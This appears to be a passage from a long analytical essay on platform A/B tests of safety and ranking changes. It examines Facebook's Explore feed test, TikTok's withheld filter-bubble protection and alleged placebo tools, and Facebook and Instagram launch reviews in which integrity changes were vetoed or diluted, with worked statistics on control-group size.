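These before-and-after figures come from outlets with good reason to be angry, and one of them is larger than the loss of Facebook traffic could have caused. Nómada normally got just under half its traffic from Facebook, so losing all of those visits would not have reduced its traffic by 57%. It had compared the new figures with six days in September, and Plaza Pública's director said that political turmoil had recently made traffic in Guatemala unusually high. Part of Nómada's loss probably happened because the news had calmed down.

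In *Facebook News Feed Changes*, Settles (2018) made a better comparison, using similar publishers in nearby countries without the test. From November to January, Facebook's share of traffic fell more than twice as much at sites in the test countries. Those sites' total traffic in 2017 was also over 10% lower than in 2016, while traffic to sites elsewhere mostly grew. The test can't explain the whole decline, because it covered only the last fifth of the year. Even losing a quarter of all visits during those weeks would have lowered the annual total by only 5%. Traffic in the test countries seems to have been following a different trend already, a common problem when comparing a handful of countries.

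Some news sites lost much of their reach on Facebook but little of their total traffic. Views of Facebook posts by Denník N, a Slovak subscription newspaper, fell by nearly 50%, but its total traffic fell by only 3% in November and 6% in December. Smith, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, found surprisingly little effect on traffic to Slovak news sites overall, and suggested that most of their visitors from social media came through links that friends shared. Soy502 was at far greater risk because it got 60% to 70% of its traffic from Facebook.

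If friends' sharing decides which news people see, the news that people like to share gains an advantage. Filip Struhárik, Denník N's social media editor, tracked reactions, comments and shares on Slovak pages month by month. As Owen describes the charts in *Plus*, interactions fell on both mainstream pages and pages that published fake news when the test began. The fake-news pages soon recovered and ended above their old level, while the mainstream pages hadn't recovered by January 2018. Struhárik's explanation was that people "don't share boring news with boring facts".

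This is the best evidence that the wide test showed something a short one would have missed, because a test that stopped in the first days would have recorded a fall for both kinds of page. But it is one editor's tally in one country, at a newspaper the test had hurt. The evidence from Bolivia is weaker. False posts about how to mark ballots spread during the judicial elections in December, but nobody knows how many would have spread without the test.

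Facebook announced MSI in January 2018, while the Explore test was still running. Critics asked whether MSI would also help fake news by showing fewer publishers' posts. Within days of the announcement, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, answered on Twitter that there were "definitely risks, including more uncivil conversations, less informative stories", but he expected more good than harm because most interactions were on friends' posts. He had not mentioned the risk of incivility in the announcement.

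The Explore test ended on 1 March 2018. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that people in surveys were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that having two feeds didn't help them connect more with friends and family. He gave no numbers. He also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to reach, and said Facebook would change how it chose test locations and told people about tests.

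The test did harm news outlets, but the first reason Facebook gave for dropping the idea was that users were dissatisfied, and it could have learned that without testing in six countries. People can say whether they like a feed without Page posts even if their friends still have the old one. A few thousand survey answers from a random 1% of users would probably have been enough to reject the idea, and no outlet would have lost more than about 1% of its audience on Facebook. Khmerload's chief executive, In Vichet, asked for something close to this in October 2017, when he suggested that Facebook use part of a country's population.

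The test did so much harm because of the countries Facebook chose. Serbia's government dominated television and the tabloids, and independent journalists had moved online. Of the country's 4.7 million internet users, 3.5 million were on Facebook. In Cambodia the test coincided with a government crackdown on the press and on campaign groups, some of which lost up to 60% of their traffic, according to Quartz's *Facebook’s power to undermine democracy is getting stronger*. When Nieman Lab asked why Facebook had picked these six countries, the company gave no answer specific to them.

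Nobody in the country-wide test had agreed to take part. Users in A/B tests are rarely asked either, but they can still get the news from someone outside the test. When the test covers a whole country, there may be no such person nearby. Facebook warned Soy502 in advance, but Vichet learned that Cambodia was included from press reports two days after the test began. A small survey by Khmerload found that most of its readers hadn't noticed its posts were missing.

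A country-wide test can still do less harm than launching a change everywhere and discovering its effects afterward. This is true only of a change that has already passed a test on individual users, including surveys, and that seems likely to alter what publishers produce. For such a change, Facebook could have picked one country with strong independent broadcasters and no upcoming election, told publishers there beforehand, and set a loss of traffic at which it would stop the test.

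## Testing a safety change by withholding it from some users

When a company tests a protection, the control group goes without a feature the company built because it thought users needed it. TikTok ran such a test on about 15 million Americans. The test became public in August 2026 through a confidential document from lawsuits against social media companies.

### TikTok's backtest

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos in the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations. Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* quotes the company's concern about material that "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". Examples included extreme dieting and loneliness. By early 2022 the change had reached 90% of US users. TikTok kept the other 10% on the old version without announcing it.

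Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the test on 4 August 2026 in an article that *The Headline Shook Me* (No One Planned This) reproduces. The article drew on a 14-page review that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. The teams called the decision on how many users to affect "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and checked whether safety changes were working as intended. Both accounts may be true, because one control group can measure both harm and app use, but the two purposes call for different group sizes and test lengths.

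The review concerned one control-group account, belonging to a 16-year-old boy in New York State. TikTok had randomly selected his account for the test on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide that February. TikTok doesn't usually examine one person's viewing, and did so only after Businessweek asked for comment on a story about him.

The staff analysed 7,563 videos that the account received in his last two weeks. About 73% dealt with themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness and breakups without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. The staff concluded that the account was in a "filter bubble", a feed that keeps returning to the same subject, and that TikTok's measures against this "did not take effect on this user by design".

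This doesn't establish that the test caused his death. We can't tell from one account what he would have seen with the protection on, or how that would have affected him. The 73% also covers a broad category that includes videos meant to prevent suicide. And TikTok should have removed the rule-breaking videos for all users, whether or not they had the protection. Comparing the test's two groups would at least show how much the change reduced such videos on average, but TikTok doesn't appear to have published a comparison.

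To "prevent future incidents", the review recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and cutting each person's time in it from as much as a year to seven days. An update to the review warned that a group one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million Americans "at risk for falling into bubbles".

A former team leader in TikTok's safety department told Businessweek that he hadn't known about the test. He said that such tests were common in the industry, but that this control group was much too large and the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. TikTok said it had since refined how it runs these tests, but gave no details.

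### Questions and replies

In April 2023 a House committee asked TikTok to list all cases in which A/B tests of its algorithm had harmed users. TikTok replied in May, two months after the review, that its Community Guidelines applied to everything on the platform, including during A/B tests. It didn't mention the backtest or address the reason for the protection, which was that videos allowed by the guidelines could still do harm when shown in clusters.

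The disclosure in 2026 brought a letter from two senators, a Republican and a Democrat. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) sent TikTok 13 questions on 19 August and set a deadline of 1 September. They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works, but objected to the focus on engagement and to the inclusion of minors. They asked:

- how many minors of each age were in each group;
- who approved the test, and whether anyone assessed the risks beforehand;
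- which metrics TikTok used, and how the two groups differed in the end;
- whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement;
- whether it still withholds protections from minors to measure business effects.

No answer from TikTok appears to have become public. The company didn't respond to a request for comment on the senators' letter, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). The day after the deadline, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was demanding answers. TikTok also withdrew from a public meeting on national security with the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman said the company had cited its child-safety litigation (*TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*, 2026).

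When New York sued TikTok in 2024, it accused the company of misleading the public about how well tools such as "Refresh" worked (City & State, 2024). A judge unsealed an amended complaint in October 2026. It alleges that the backtest gave users "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design", according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026). In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience" but denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

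The two sides use different baselines. Users in the control group were no worse off than before the change, but if the protection worked, they were worse off than the other 90%. TikTok's own staff used the other 90% as the baseline in March 2023, when they counted the people still at risk.

### The alleged placebo tools

New York's amended complaint also describes "ghost" tests of Algo Refresh, a TikTok tool that let users reset their recommendations. In *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, Novak Jones (2026) reports the state's allegation that thousands of users, including teenagers and children, turned the tool on and got a version that did nothing, but believed it had worked. The state alleges that TikTok ran these tests repeatedly in 2023 to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. It also alleges that even the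 working version changed recommendations only temporarily.

According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the tool was meant to give users transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to "understand how they work in the real world".

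If the allegation is true, the timing would make the tests harder to defend. In March 2023, while Businessweek was preparing its first story about the boy, TikTok's communications staff hoped to speed up the release of a tool for refreshing the For You feed, apparently the one in the tests. They wanted to "show progress ahead of the story".

A placebo button helps researchers separate the effect of new recommendations from the effect of pressing reset, which may make people feel better about a feed that hasn't changed. But these users had noticed a problem and asked for help, and a false confirmation could have stopped them from trying something else, such as deleting the app. TikTok could have measured the tool's overall effect by comparing people who had the button with people who hadn't been offered it yet. If it needed the placebo, it could have asked for volunteers and told them that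 the button might not work at first.

### What a control group can teach

Without a control group, a company can't separate a protection's effect from other influences, such as the start of the school holidays. A protection can also backfire, for example if users who are shown fewer videos on a subject start searching for it.

TikTok's screen-time prompt shows that a sensible-looking protection can have little effect. By default, the prompt appeared after 60 minutes of use a day. In tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports these figures from a Kentucky complaint whose redactions had failed. The average could hide a larger effect on a few people, since it would also fall by 1.5 minutes if 3% of teenagers each cut their use by 50 minutes. Still, most teenagers evidently kept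 using the app after the prompt.

TikTok learned that the prompt barely reduced use and publicised it anyway. The company measured the prompt's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", so the prompt could succeed without reducing anyone's use. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and the complaint alleges that TikTok never revisited the issue. A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. But if the quoted definition of success is accurate and complete, the test could not have changed the decision.

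Measuring how a protection affects daily use can also be reasonable, since a recovery like the one in YouTube's watch time helps a safety team defend its work. Whether the test is ethical depends on what the company would do if use fell and stayed down. If it would keep the protection anyway, the measurement only helps it plan its budget, which is a weak reason to leave millions of people unprotected. If it would remove the protection, it is using the control group to decide how much use it is willing to lose for safety. TikTok's answer to the senators' question about dropped features would help show which of these TikTok would do.

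### Limits borrowed from medicine

Medical researchers also give some people a treatment and withhold it from others, but they work under rules that platforms don't follow. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may give the control group no treatment if no proven one exists. If one does, they need a compelling scientific reason to withhold it, and withholding it must not add to participants' risk of serious or irreversible harm. Participants normally give informed consent and can leave. An independent ethics committee approves the trial, and in many large trials a separate board watches the results and can recommend stopping early.

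By these standards, a small test before launch is much easier to justify than a long backtest. TikTok had good evidence of the problem before 2022. According to Allyn and colleagues, one employee who followed several accounts devoted to sadness ended up in a "negative" filter bubble after 20 minutes. This didn't prove that the new protection would fix the problem, so the company could still learn something from a control group. By the time TikTok gave the change to 90% of users, it presumably had some evidence that the change worked. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls the 90–10 split odd, because Google starts experiments with a small group and expands them later. A backtest always follows a wide release, so the order isn't unusual, but by then the company is withholding a change it has judged good enough for nearly everyone else.

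A wrongful death complaint filed in Delaware in July 2026 compares such tests to relaxing the standards for children's car seats to see whether more would sell. The comparison is fair for a protection with a known benefit, but less fair for one that nobody has tested. Engineers can test a car seat by crashing it with a dummy inside, but a test account is a poor substitute for a lonely teenager when testing a protection on a platform.

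Medical rules could also make matters worse if regulators applied them only to tests. A company that never builds a protection leaves all its users without it, and doesn't need a committee's approval. Blackburn argues that the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in the current session. If such a law penalized companies for using control groups but not for launching ineffective protections, they would have a reason to launch more screen-time prompts without measuring their effects.

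Releasing a protection in random order avoids much of the conflict between testing it and giving it to everyone. Each week the company gives it to another randomly chosen quarter of users, so everyone has it within a month. Those still waiting serve as the control group. This can measure the early effect on what people see, but not changes that take half a year to appear.

### Ten per cent or one per cent

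The uncertainty in a comparison of two groups depends on both sizes:

standard error = σ × √(1 ÷ control group + 1 ÷ everyone else)

With 150 million users, a 10% control group has 15 million people and a 1% group has 1.5 million. Using the smaller group means a tenth as many people go without the protection, but it roughly triples the standard error, and therefore the smallest effect that the test can reliably detect.

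The next table gives the smallest relative change detectable with each control group, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The starting rates are invented.

| Control group | People without the protection | Opens the app on a given day (1 in 2) | Feed dominated by despair (1 in 1,000) | Serious injury (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.08% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.23% | 7.3% | 73% |
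| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.7% | 23% | None |

The 1% group could detect a loss of about 170,000 daily users out of 75 million, and the 10% group could detect a loss of about 57,000. That difference is unlikely to affect a decision about a safety feature. To test whether the change broke up harmful streams, even a 0.1% group would have been large enough to detect a reduction of a quarter, and a protection that achieves less than that needs improving anyway.

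Measuring serious injuries is the only statistical reason for a group as large as 10%. But the extra precision would come from counting injuries, about 150 in this example, among people the company had left unprotected. Medical rules are meant to prevent gaining precision this way. TikTok also couldn't see most of these injuries in its own data, so a larger group would have given it little reliable information about them.

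A week is long enough to see what a feed contains. According to one internal TikTok document, users were in filter bubbles after 30 minutes of use in one sitting. Habits change more slowly, so the review's seven-day limit rules out most of what a holdout could show about long-term use.

The limit is also less strict than it looks if new people keep replacing the old ones. If a different 1% of users went without the protection each week for a year, nobody would be unprotected for more than seven days, but 52% of users would be unprotected at some point. That adds up to 78 million person-weeks without the protection, compared with 1.5 million for a single one-week test on 1% of users and 780 million if the same 10% went without it all year.

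### Minors, early stopping and approval

Minors may benefit most from the protection and may respond differently from adults, so a test that excludes them may not show how well it works for them. A company could instead give every minor the protection and randomly vary its strength, for instance by limiting videos on a sensitive subject to one in ten for some and one in twenty for others. This would show whether a stronger version works better, without leaving any known minor on the old feed. The protection wouldn't reach children who gave a false age at sign-up, so the adult test needs safeguards as well.

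As a safeguard, TikTok's former team leader suggested excluding some content from the test. Everyone would get the limits on suicide and self-harm videos, and the control group would lack only the limits on milder subjects, such as breakups.

Another option is to stop the test for one person at a time. Software could turn the protection on for any user in the control group once, say, 30% of a day's videos concerned suicide, self-harm or despair. If the company uses reaching that threshold as the outcome and records it before turning the protection on, the test loses no data on that measure. The review's broad categories covered more than 80% of the videos in the boy's last two weeks, so a rule like this based on them would have taken his account out of the control group. Nobody can know whether that would have changed anything for him.

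The whole test also needs a stopping rule, such as ending it once feeds dominated by despair are clearly more common in the control group. Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% threshold, have about a 14% chance of producing at least one. Boards that monitor medical trials therefore often demand much stronger evidence at early checks. A platform can use a looser rule for a protection it already plans to keep, because a false alarm only means everyone gets it sooner. The stopping rule shouldn't rely on daily use, which may stay high while the harm continues.

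These choices are easiest to make before the test, and for someone who doesn't have to meet a growth target. As far as the published record shows, TikTok reviewed the size and duration of its control group in detail only after a reporter asked about a death. The former team leader's account suggests that at least some safety staff had no chance to object earlier. A company could require the safety team to sign off on any test that withholds a protection, and attach the calculation that justifies how many people will go without it.

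## The launch decision and who could override a check

A team may come to the launch review with good evidence that its change reduces harm and equally good evidence that it makes people open the app less often. Reviewers then have to judge how many visits they would give up to show people one fewer false story, which can't be settled with statistics. At Facebook, the people who made this decision usually hadn't run the test themselves.

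### Putting a price on harm

An employee who left Facebook in December 2020 wrote this trade-off as a formula. It appears in one of two notes in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked internal document. A team's goal might be to raise

engagement − β × prevalence

Engagement could be sessions or MSI, and prevalence is the share of views that go to harmful posts. β is the weight the company gives to harm, so a higher β means it will give up more engagement for the same reduction in prevalence.

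Suppose a team has tested a strong and a weak demotion of likely misinformation. At a β of 0.02, the reviewers would give up 0.02% of sessions to cut views of misinformation by 1%.

| Demotion | Sessions | Views of misinformation | Net value at β = 0.02 | Net value at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.20% | −20% | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Weak | No change | −6% | +0.12 | +0.03 |

The strong demotion is the better choice if reducing false stories is given the higher value, but it isn't worth launching at the lower value. If sessions must not fall at all, the strong demotion fails whatever the value, and would do so even if it removed every false story on the platform.

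Facebook's β isn't public, and the company may never have had one. Setting β before the test lets a safety team predict which changes will pass. If the reviewers set it in the meeting, it can depend on who attends. Sometimes one side of the trade-off has no number, as when OpenAI weighed testers' misgivings about its April 2025 GPT-4o update against good results from users.

### Who had to agree

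*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a review that Facebook staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Under this review, every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. If they couldn't agree, they put the competing views to Zuckerberg.

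The policy department was also responsible for Facebook's relations with governments. Its head, Joel Kaplan, was a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. The department's objections ended work on a classifier for extremely polarised content, and the review also stopped a plan to demote political clickbait more than other clickbait. The departing employee wrote that policy staff commonly blocked launches that would hurt politically sensitive people or publishers. A colleague quoted in the note gave an example from July 2020, when reviewers vetoed changes to group recommendations because the changes might provoke accusations of bias during the election campaign.

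Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Kaplan said he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. A demotion can change what millions of people read, so it makes sense to get a second opinion from outside the team, but a department that has to maintain good relations with politicians isn't a neutral source for one.

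The departing employee proposed that policy staff explain decisions to politicians without helping to make them. A colleague said that Twitter already separated the two jobs. Other colleagues were doubtful. One thought the company was already restricting too much speech, and another worried that following the advice might hasten Facebook's demise.

In 2017 a dispute over "Sparing Sharing", a proposal from an integrity team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, reached Zuckerberg. The proposal would reduce the spread of posts that Facebook's most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts influences Facebook's ranking far more than someone who does so on 15. The most active accounts were also unusually partisan, and some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

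Kaplan and other executives objected. People familiar with his comments recalled him asking about a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example, but said he was concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followers. After a short meeting, Zuckerberg approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%.

An 80% cut like this can remove more than 80% of the penalty's benefit. For example, if the original penalty lowered a spammy post's score from 100 to 50, the post would rank below a family photo with a score of 80. At a fifth of the strength, the penalty would lower the score only to 90, and the post would still rank above the photo.

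### Downstream MSI

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who aren't friends or followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the score that predicted interactions further along the chain of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing it for civic and health posts helped limit false content in early tests. Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020.

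The integrity team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, briefed Zuckerberg and wrote in a memo that April, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition was especially unfavourable to the change, because removing a term that was in the score to raise MSI would probably lower MSI, as the reshare limit had in 2019, even if the change worked as designed. The published accounts don't include a threshold for a "material" loss, so it isn't clear whether the team knew what would pass.

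Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team's job was to find and reduce such problems. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects. The announcement came 16 months after Stepanov's memo and still covered only political content.

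In the second note in the document leaked from Facebook, the departing employee, who also wanted to reduce harm, argues against the proposed "de-amplification", meaning a penalty on the downstream part of the score. A dog video and a hoax might both score 12, with the dog video getting 4 points from the viewer's own predicted response and 8 from later reshares, and the hoax getting 9 and 3. Removing the downstream part would put the hoax first. Demoting posts based on the probability that they are false would lower the hoax instead, so the company could reduce harm more for the same loss of engagement.

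This objection is good where Facebook has a classifier that recognises false posts, but much weaker in the at-risk countries of the Big Levers experiment, which its classifiers covered poorly.

The employee also explained how later launches could undo de-amplification. The employee believed that A/B tests still counted downstream engagement in full. If the penalty suppressed a popular kind of clickbait, an engineer who found another signal that promoted it would see engagement rise and have a change ready to launch. That change could reverse the original safety measure without anyone arguing against the measure or even knowing that they were reversing it. To prevent this, a company has to correct the metric it uses for later tests as well as the ranking score.

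### "Bad for the world"

Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that people were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many users. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, then demoted those posts.

The first test reduced the visibility of objectionable posts. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote in November 2020, and this "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

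In the published account, no executive vetoed the stronger demotion. The team, knowing that executives watched sessions closely, redesigned the change itself. A list of launch review decisions might therefore show a safety change that passed and no override. Facebook hasn't published how much the stronger demotion affected harm or visits, so outsiders can't tell whether the team gave up a large reduction in harm to keep a small number of visits.

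Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no News Feed change was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the reporters' sources had no authority over decisions. His first claim is compatible with what happened. A change can do well on every other measure and still be rejected because of its effect on sessions, and the quoted summary gives no other reason for dropping the first version.

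Roose and colleagues describe two more features that policy staff reportedly restricted because they would mostly affect the right. "Correct the record" would have told users when they had interacted with false news. Facebook already had a version for people who had shared Covid-19 misinformation, but policy executives vetoed extending it to other subjects. The other demoted "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. Facebook used it in groups but not on Pages.

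Guy Rosen, who oversaw integrity work, denied that politics or lower use was the reason. He said the first tool was less effective than hoped, and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a Page by flooding it with abuse. Sabotage is a real risk because the demotion would give people a new reason to post abuse. But Facebook could have looked for a version that was harder to exploit, such as one that ignored comments from first-time visitors to the Page.

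After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to a temporary change that gave more weight to internal scores for the quality of publishers' journalism. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan Pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the change permanent.

### Results for particular publishers

Before the MSI launch, reviewers looked at how individual publishers would fare. Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that policy executives worried in late 2017 that the planned changes would have an outsize effect on right-leaning sites. Engineers then redesigned the changes so that left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones lost more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved the redesign.

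A longer article in Mother Jones (2020), drawing on former employees, reported that tests had shown the first version would take a "huge chunk" out of four right-wing sites, including Breitbart and the Daily Wire. Executives later saw slides with graphs for about a dozen publishers, showing that Mother Jones would lose reach and the Daily Wire would gain it. One former News Feed employee recalled the rule as "we can't do a ranking change that would hurt Breitbart", even if the change improved the feed.

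Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, wouldn't discuss the slides. "We did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers," he said, adding that many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure the reasons for them were clear and consistent. The former employees' account could still be true, because engineers can adjust a general rule until the graphs look acceptable without naming any publisher in it.

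The evidence here is weaker than for downstream MSI. The slides aren't public, the former employees are unnamed, and the magazine reporting the story had lost 37% of its own traffic from Facebook. The results for publishers don't clearly support the story either. The Daily Wire's co-chief executive said the January changes did nothing "pronounced" to its traffic. Mother Jones lists Breitbart among the sites that continued to thrive, but Comscore's figures show Breitbart's total traffic falling sharply in early 2018. Perhaps the redesign only made that loss smaller than it would have been.

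Some Republicans saw the opposite bias. Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative material.

A rule can affect one side more without being biased. Facebook's researchers had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a demotion of clickbait headlines affected conservatives more. Uribe said that in other countries, proposals like his had the opposite effect. The reviewers needed to know whether the rule made more mistakes about one side. They could have taken 1,000 demoted posts from each side, removed the publishers' names, and asked raters whether each post deserved demotion. If the raters agreed with 90% of the demotions on both sides, the unequal losses would reflect what the publishers had posted. If they agreed with 90%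 on one side and 60% on the other, the classifier would need fixing. Balancing the total losses instead, as the former employees describe, shifts some of them to publishers whose posts didn't deserve demotion.

### Hiding like counts

Project Daisy hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the number on their own. It was meant to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and improve the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper based on the Facebook Papers, gives results from a six-week test on 12% of Instagram's monthly users in late 2019.

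Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the true loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Comments fell by 2.1%. Sessions fell by 0.28%, or about ten fewer a year for a person who opens Instagram ten times a day. Teenagers also wrote fewer comments, but how often they opened the app and how long they stayed did not change significantly.

Instagram surveyed users in a separate A/B test. These are the average answers of younger users after seven weeks, on what appears to be a five-point scale.

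| Question about the last seven days | Like counts visible | Like counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How meaningful was your time on Instagram? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| How much did you care about your number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with others'? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

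The researchers listed an effect size only for the last three questions, presumably because the first two differences weren't statistically significant.

The discussion paper concludes that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Instagram's researchers were less sure and only tentatively recommended a launch. They wrote that their findings didn't strongly support it and that the case was "a judgment call". They gave some weight to the very positive response from policymakers, journalists and academics. They also advised against launching Daisy on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people".

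The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as well-being. Daisy made younger users care less about likes and compare themselves less with others, though it didn't make them feel better about their feeds in general. Since the project's stated aim was to reduce worry about likes, it partly succeeded. It would be unfair to judge it by general well-being, because ranking changes rarely shift users' answers about that either.

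Instagram planned to launch Daisy on 3 March 2020, but didn't. A later internal document discussed launching it with adjustments, or blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Daisy launched in May 2021, with like counts still visible unless users chose to hide them. Instagram said that hiding them was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". The survey supports this, since users found it harder to spot popular posts. But Instagram had tested hiding the counts by default, and the option it launched helps only users who find it and turn it on.

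George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified in August 2026 that the team had wanted "take a break", a reminder to stop scrolling, turned on by default for younger teenagers. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his explanation of why the team didn't get approval: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". At the same trial, Instagram chief Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed that only 1% to 2% of teenagers would use the optional reminder (Michigan Public, 2026). He said that there were "no silver bullets" and that Meta had to do many things that add up. Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024.

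### Reels and borderline content

Some of the most serious allegations concern decisions for which no test result is public. In March 2026 the BBC published interviews with former Meta employees, which MyJoyOnline also carried. One of them, former senior researcher Matt Motyl, said Meta launched Instagram Reels, its short-video competitor to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards.

In an internal Meta study that Motyl gave the BBC, comments on Reels were 75% more likely to be bullying or harassment than comments in Instagram's main feed, 19% more likely to be hate speech, and 7% more likely to be violent or incite violence. The BBC doesn't give the underlying rates, so these percentages don't show how common such comments were. Meta made the comparison after the launch, so it supports Motyl's view of the safeguards but doesn't show that executives ignored a warning beforehand.

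Motyl also said that safety staff could not introduce a protection without the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels, and that those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic posts got more engagement. Another former senior employee said that Meta put 700 staff into growing Reels while refusing safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people for election work.

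The allegation about borderline content comes from a different witness, an engineer the BBC calls Tim. His team had worked on reducing posts that were harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. Senior management then told him to let more of them through, because Meta was losing ground to TikTok. He recalled managers explaining that "the stock price is down", and he attributed the decision to a senior vice president.

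If this is accurate, Meta weakened a protection it already had. But the BBC gives no date for the instruction, and Tim doesn't tie it to Reels alone. Meta replied, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," and pointed to its strict policies and its investment in safety. Meta was denying deliberate amplification, whereas Tim claimed that it stopped limiting posts that its ranking would otherwise promote. If Meta ran an internal experiment with and without the limits, the results would help settle how much harm the decision caused.

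### Overrides that look like launches

A flat refusal is the easiest override to recognise. Most of the other forms leave the company with a safety feature it can announce.

| Form | Example | What an outsider would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No broad removal of downstream MSI | The test result, and the limit the change had to meet |
| Dilution | "Sparing Sharing" with 80% less weight | Test results at both strengths |
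| Narrowing | "Hate bait" demotion in groups but not on Pages | The amount of harm on Pages |
| Delay | Project Daisy, 14 months after its planned date | What the company learned while it waited |
| Making it optional | "Take a break" for younger teenagers | The share of users expected to turn it on |
| Demanding zero cost | Fixes that must not reduce growth | The loss the company would accept |

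The number of safety features a company has launched is a poor measure of how often it followed its checks, because it may have launched weaker versions than it tested. A demotion that reduced harmful views by 20% in its test would reduce them by only 3% if the company launched a version half as effective and applied it only to a category with 30% of those views. Readers could see the difference if the company published both figures.

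The demand that a change cause no losses applies even before the review. Several Facebook employees told Roose and colleagues that they often had to show that a fix for misinformation wouldn't anger powerful partisans or reduce growth. Taken literally, the second condition would block almost every change that has no effect on sessions, because the 95% confidence interval for such a change lies entirely above zero only 2.5% of the time.

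A looser rule might reject any change that causes a statistically significant drop in one of the company's main metrics. With 20 independent metrics, a change that affects none of them would still have about a 40% chance of appearing to lower at least one. Real metrics overlap, so the chance would be smaller, but a safety team would still reject some good changes because of noise.

The rule is especially lopsided if a growth team's change passes unless someone proves it increases harm. Rare harms are hard to detect, so uncertainty favors the growth team over the safety team. A fairer review would set a tolerable loss for each kind of change, such as a 0.1% drop in sessions for a safety change and a 1% rise in reports for a growth change, and hold both teams to the same standard of proof.

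### When fewer sessions mean a loss to users

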